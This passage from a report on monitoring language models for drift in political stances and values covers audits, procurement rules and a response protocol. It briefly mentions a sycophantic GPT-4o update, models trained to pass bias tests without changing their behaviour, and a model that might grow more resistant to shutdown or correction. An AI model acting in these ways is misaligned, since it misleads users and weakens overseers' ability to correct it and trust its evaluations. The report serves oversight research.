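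Only people who have a model's weights can do any of this. For closed models, that means the developer and anyone it gives access to them. Kaplan suggests that outsiders can recover much of the same information by testing with reasoning off, but reasoning can't be turned off in some models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### How far an outsider can trace a cause

An investigator studying a closed model can check causes outside training, such as the wording of the questions, who appears to be asking and the judge. But the model's answers alone can't identify which part of training caused a shift. ChatGPT's rightward movement on the Political Compass, for example, could have come from more neutral examples in supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs with a political contrast, narrow training on another subject or a different teacher model. Outsiders can use a commercial fine-tuning service, as Graham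 and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, to test whether a certain kind of data can cause a shift, but this doesn't show that the developer used such data.

Conclusions about a fine-tune are firmer when the weights are published. If R1 and R1 1776 answer differently under the same settings, Perplexity's fine-tuning caused the difference, although the comparison does not show which training examples were responsible.

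A few developers also publish checkpoints from each stage of training, so anyone can find the stage at which a stance changed. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used checkpoints of an open model, Tülu 3, to track habits the model picked up in supervised fine-tuning. Later stages strengthened some and weakened others, but most persisted. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared OLMo 2 checkpoints on a memory task. Failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. The paper warns that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one training objective, since each stage can differ from the last in several ways.

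Separating those causes requires repeating the training with one thing changed, which takes the training data and computing power as well as the weights. Outsiders have done this with small open models, but only the developer can do it for a model like Gemini.

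## What drift detection can offer oversight

Measuring a shift in values helps oversight only if someone can act on the result. The developer can act first, by surveying the new version and the current one before release and withholding the new one if its answers have changed in ways nobody intended. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 only after it had reached users. Comparing how the old and new versions answered different kinds of people might have caught the problem sooner.

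After a model's release, organisations that build products on it can repeat surveys to detect unannounced changes. If a survey showed a shift, a news site whose chatbot explains party manifestos could switch to a fixed snapshot of the model, or turn the feature off while it investigates. A regulator that had accepted an earlier audit could demand a new one. The surveys would also give researchers, journalists and election officials a public record of what models were telling people on a given date. Anyone can also compare a shift with what the developer has published about how its models should behave.

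### Published specifications as a yardstick

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and it includes a commitment to keep ChatGPT objective by default. OpenAI based its evaluation of political bias on this document. An outsider can turn the five faults that the evaluation's judge model looks for into predictions, write them down before a release and check them afterwards. For example, a version that follows the specification more closely should present fewer political opinions as its own and refuse fewer political questions without good reason.

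In Timoneda's study, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position on abortion, even with users who had revealed nothing about themselves. This is a good reason to ask OpenAI whether it intended the result. The finding does not prove that the answers broke OpenAI's rules, because the users asked directly whether abortion should be legal, and Timoneda also counted an answer as taking a position if it stated one side as fact.

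Investigators can use a specification of this kind to show that a model has become less even-handed, but not to decide which tax policy the model should favour. The specification can also change. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Investigators should therefore save the text in force when each model came out. Otherwise a later edit could make an earlier shift look intended.

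### How an audit goes out of date

Some rules treat an audit as valid for a fixed period. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year. Facchini tested whether an audit of a hosted model would still describe that model a year later.

The models in the study decided whether and how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious universities in the same countries, such as the University of Utah. Each run showed a model 216 founder profiles, repeating every profile 25 times. Facchini collected answers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to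 models from five developers.

Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. In October, six models also judged pitches from five other industries. The preference was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini chose this preference because it is large enough to follow over time, and does not argue that it is unfair.

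The size and form of the bias were less stable. Of the four models from 2025, only a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. The extra money it gave elite founders had fallen from 16,950 to 12,966 euros, and its preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit had changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change remained significant after Facchini corrected for multiple tests and treated the 36 names as the independent units.

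The prompts were identical to the last byte, and a repeat five weeks after the September 2026 run gave nearly the same elite preference. However, there is no record of which model produced the 2025 replies, and Facchini chose the hypotheses about change after seeing the data from the first two dates. The evidence for an unannounced change in the snapshot is therefore moderate.

The successors differed from the older models more clearly. DeepSeek V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, while its successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported a large improvement. Mistral's results could mislead an auditor in a different way. Its successor's elite gap in euros was slightly smaller, but the standardised effect size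 more than doubled because the amounts it awarded varied much less. Both comparisons span a year, so they combine the effect of the new model with any effect of elapsed time.

Facchini also read the policies and contracts of the five developers and of Together AI, the platform that hosted the DeepSeek models. Stated notice before a model's retirement ranged from none to six months:

| Provider | Stated minimum notice for generally available models | Notice given for a model in the study |
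|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only (DeepSeek V3.1) |

OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but nothing in the replies indicated the switch.

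Facchini proposes that every reply should identify the version that produced it, and that a change of model should trigger a new audit, however recent the last one was. Organisations that use hosted models should choose fixed versions where they can, treat a retirement notice or a redirect as a reason to test again, and save the exact prompt and scoring rules. The DeepSeek result shows why they should also measure more than one outcome.

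These proposals would work equally well for political stances. Facchini also proposes auditing a whole class of models instead of one, but this would work less well because it relies on the models sharing a bias, as they did with elite universities. Political stances differ more between developers, and Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 suggests that a new release can reverse how a model answers some users. An audit of the class would miss such a reversal. Audits triggered by announced changes would also miss unannounced ones, unless someone surveys the model regularly between audits.

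### The case for continuous public monitoring

Metaxa and Engler want that regular survey to be public and permanent. They compare it to long-running panels that track education, family finances and the labour market, many of them federally funded. Their case rests partly on how many people now get political information from chatbots. In a February 2026 poll they cite, 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use one to learn about candidates or elections.

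In a study of 19 models and more than 700 political issues, further training and prompting made models more persuasive but less accurate. A new release could therefore change how strongly a model influences people as well as which side it takes.

Short-lived changes are the best argument for frequent testing. AI Watchman, which Metaxa helped build, recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September 2025, and the rate returned to its earlier level a week later. A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the rise. Metaxa and Engler have an interest in seeing such projects funded, but the argument for frequent testing does not depend on their system.

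Cost is the most immediate objection. Metaxa and Engler estimate that a monitor has to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. A weekly survey of 400 questions with 20 repeats needs 416,000 replies a year for one model, one language and one kind of asker. Five models and six kinds of asker would raise the total to about 12.5 million. A monitor that measures only the average shift on a topic could save money by repeating each question less often. Metaxa and Engler suggest that universities and foundations share one system, and that developers offer researchers cheaper access.

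Developers may not want to help outsiders monitor their models. Metaxa and Engler note that social media companies gave researchers access to data only grudgingly, and that some took legal action against researchers. AI companies have similar reasons to avoid public criticism. Metaxa and Engler therefore want legislators to create a safe harbour that legally protects people who audit models in the public interest. A monitor can use the paid API without a developer's cooperation, but the results may differ from what users of the chat product see.

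False alarms are easier to deal with. Weekly tests on many topics will produce dozens of them a year, but statistical corrections and retests remove most.

The hardest objection is that people disagree about what a neutral model would do. Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", OpenAI for "objectivity", and Meta for a model that can explain both sides of a contentious issue. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality always serves the public. They cite research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias, which suggests that forcing a model back to the political centre could make it less accurate. For example, a model that moved towards the midpoint between the parties on climate change could become less consistent with the scientific evidence.

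A drift survey can detect a change in a model's expressed values without settling which values are right. Two people who disagree about immigration can still agree that a model's support for it fell from 60% to 45%. They need a shared standard only to judge whether the drop was a fault.

### What the rules require

The US federal government has the most direct rules on political neutrality, but they apply only to the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets truthfulness and ideological neutrality as principles for these models. It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If truthfulness and neutrality conflict, as the research cited by Metaxa and Engler suggests, a vendor could struggle to satisfy both.

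*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the order. New contracts for language models must include terms on the two principles, and agencies must give their staff a way to report outputs that violate them. Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guidance and a contact point for complaints. An agency may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as those that use matched pairs of political prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

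The memo sets no test, no baseline and no limit on drift. When a vendor adds new components to a model, the memo asks agencies only to "consider" requesting updated disclosures. A model could therefore pass at purchase and drift later, and no one would have to measure it again. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

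A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, comes closer to covering drift. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), large technology companies had objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles" in a draft. The final version mostly drops the phrase and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

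As Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less truthful. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. The GSA contract clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The override matters because the standard contracts that Facchini read let providers change or withdraw their services.

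The GSA clause still leaves large gaps. If a model moved from leaning slightly left to leaning slightly right, without becoming more biased overall or worse in the other listed ways, the contractor might not have to report it. A contractor that does not run a drift survey may not know that anything has changed. The clause gives the government a right to test but does not appear to set a timetable. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the part of the clause that combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. A buyer could use that access to survey both versions while the older one still runs.

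The European Union's AI Act deals with repeat testing more than with politics. Facchini reads Article 72 as requiring a company that offers a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life. But the developer of the underlying model still controls that model, and the Act sets no notice period for changing it. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's code of practice also calls for developers of large models to reduce the risk of harmful manipulation. Metaxa and Engler think this could cover the manipulation of political answers, but it would be hard to apply to unintended drift.

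State laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do not fill the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws cover severe safety risks, and a change in a model's view of taxation would not normally count as one. Metaxa and Engler also cite a review of state bills on AI and elections, which found proposals to address election misinformation from chatbots but no enacted law.

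None of these rules requires a developer to measure how its models' political stances change between versions, or to publish the result.

### What a shift is evidence of

A shift may be an improvement, such as a fall in accommodation, or a response to new facts. Overseers should therefore investigate an alarm before treating the shift as a violation.

A stable score does not prove stable behaviour either, because developers can train for it, and OpenAI built its bias evaluation partly for that purpose. Facchini describes a study by Botelho and Wang in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win. Those models would have passed a test that counted only last places. Hidden questions and several different measures make it harder to pass in this way.

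Political stances are also weak evidence about the dispositions that matter most for safety, such as whether a model accepts correction or shutdown. Kaplan's experiments on small models tested acceptance of oversight but not political views, while audits such as Timoneda's tested political views but not acceptance of oversight, so neither kind of study can show whether the two change together. A model could become more resistant to being stopped while keeping every political stance, or move left on housing and still accept correction as before.

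An unexplained political shift is still a reason to rerun safety tests, because it suggests that something in the model or its settings has changed, and narrow training can have wide effects. Most of the survey method also works for safety questions. An investigator can ask two versions the same questions about accepting shutdown, run a null test and compare the answers item by item. The comparison needs to cover more than one reasoning setting, since Kaplan found that reasoning could hide most of a change.

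### A response protocol

A monitoring group should publish its thresholds, including a separate one for refusals, before it collects any data, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing them to suit the result. Suppose the 400-question survey described above has 20 questions on each of 20 topics. If the baseline is the same size as a weekly sample, random variation in the answers gives a topic's shift a standard error of at most 3.5 points. Investigating every topic that moves by 10 points or more would cause at most about five false alarms a year for each model. The group should repeat the test within a day or two, with new answers and baseline answers it had held back. That would remove nearly all the false alarms and catch most episodes that last only a week.

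If the retest still shows the shift, people should read the answers. Two readers could each read 50 answers from before the alarm and 50 from after it, shuffled and with the dates removed. They would record each answer's stance without seeing the judge model's label, and note whether the later answers refer to new events or differ only in length and layout. If the readers find no change in stance, the group should log the alarm as a scoring problem and check the judge model.

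The group should next write to the developer, giving the model's identifier, the dates and a sample of the model's answers to questions that are already public. It should ask whether the weights, system prompt, filters or routing changed, whether the developer intended the effect, and which part of the developer's specification covers it. For a shift on a political question, two weeks is a reasonable deadline for a reply. If the shift concerns the model's acceptance of shutdown or correction, the group should contact the developer as soon as the retest confirms it.

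The group should publish the result whether or not the developer replies, with the size of the shift, its margin of error and the answers themselves. It should also publish the weeks in which nothing happened, because a record that contains only alarms would make models look less stable than they are. What happens next depends on the finding:

| Finding | Who acts | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only style or length changed | Monitoring group | Recheck the judge and keep the old baseline |
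| Refusals rose on one topic | Developer | Explain which safeguard changed, and correct it if the rise was a mistake |
| The developer intended the shift, and its specification supports it | Monitoring group | Publish the explanation and start a new baseline next to the old one |
| Nobody can explain the shift | Developer and organisations that use the model | Rerun safety tests; move to a fixed snapshot where one exists |
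| The shift affects a decision covered by an earlier audit | Regulator or compliance team | Order a new audit of the current version |
| A federal agency uses the model under the GSA clause | Contracting officer | Run the government's own tests and suspend use if necessary |
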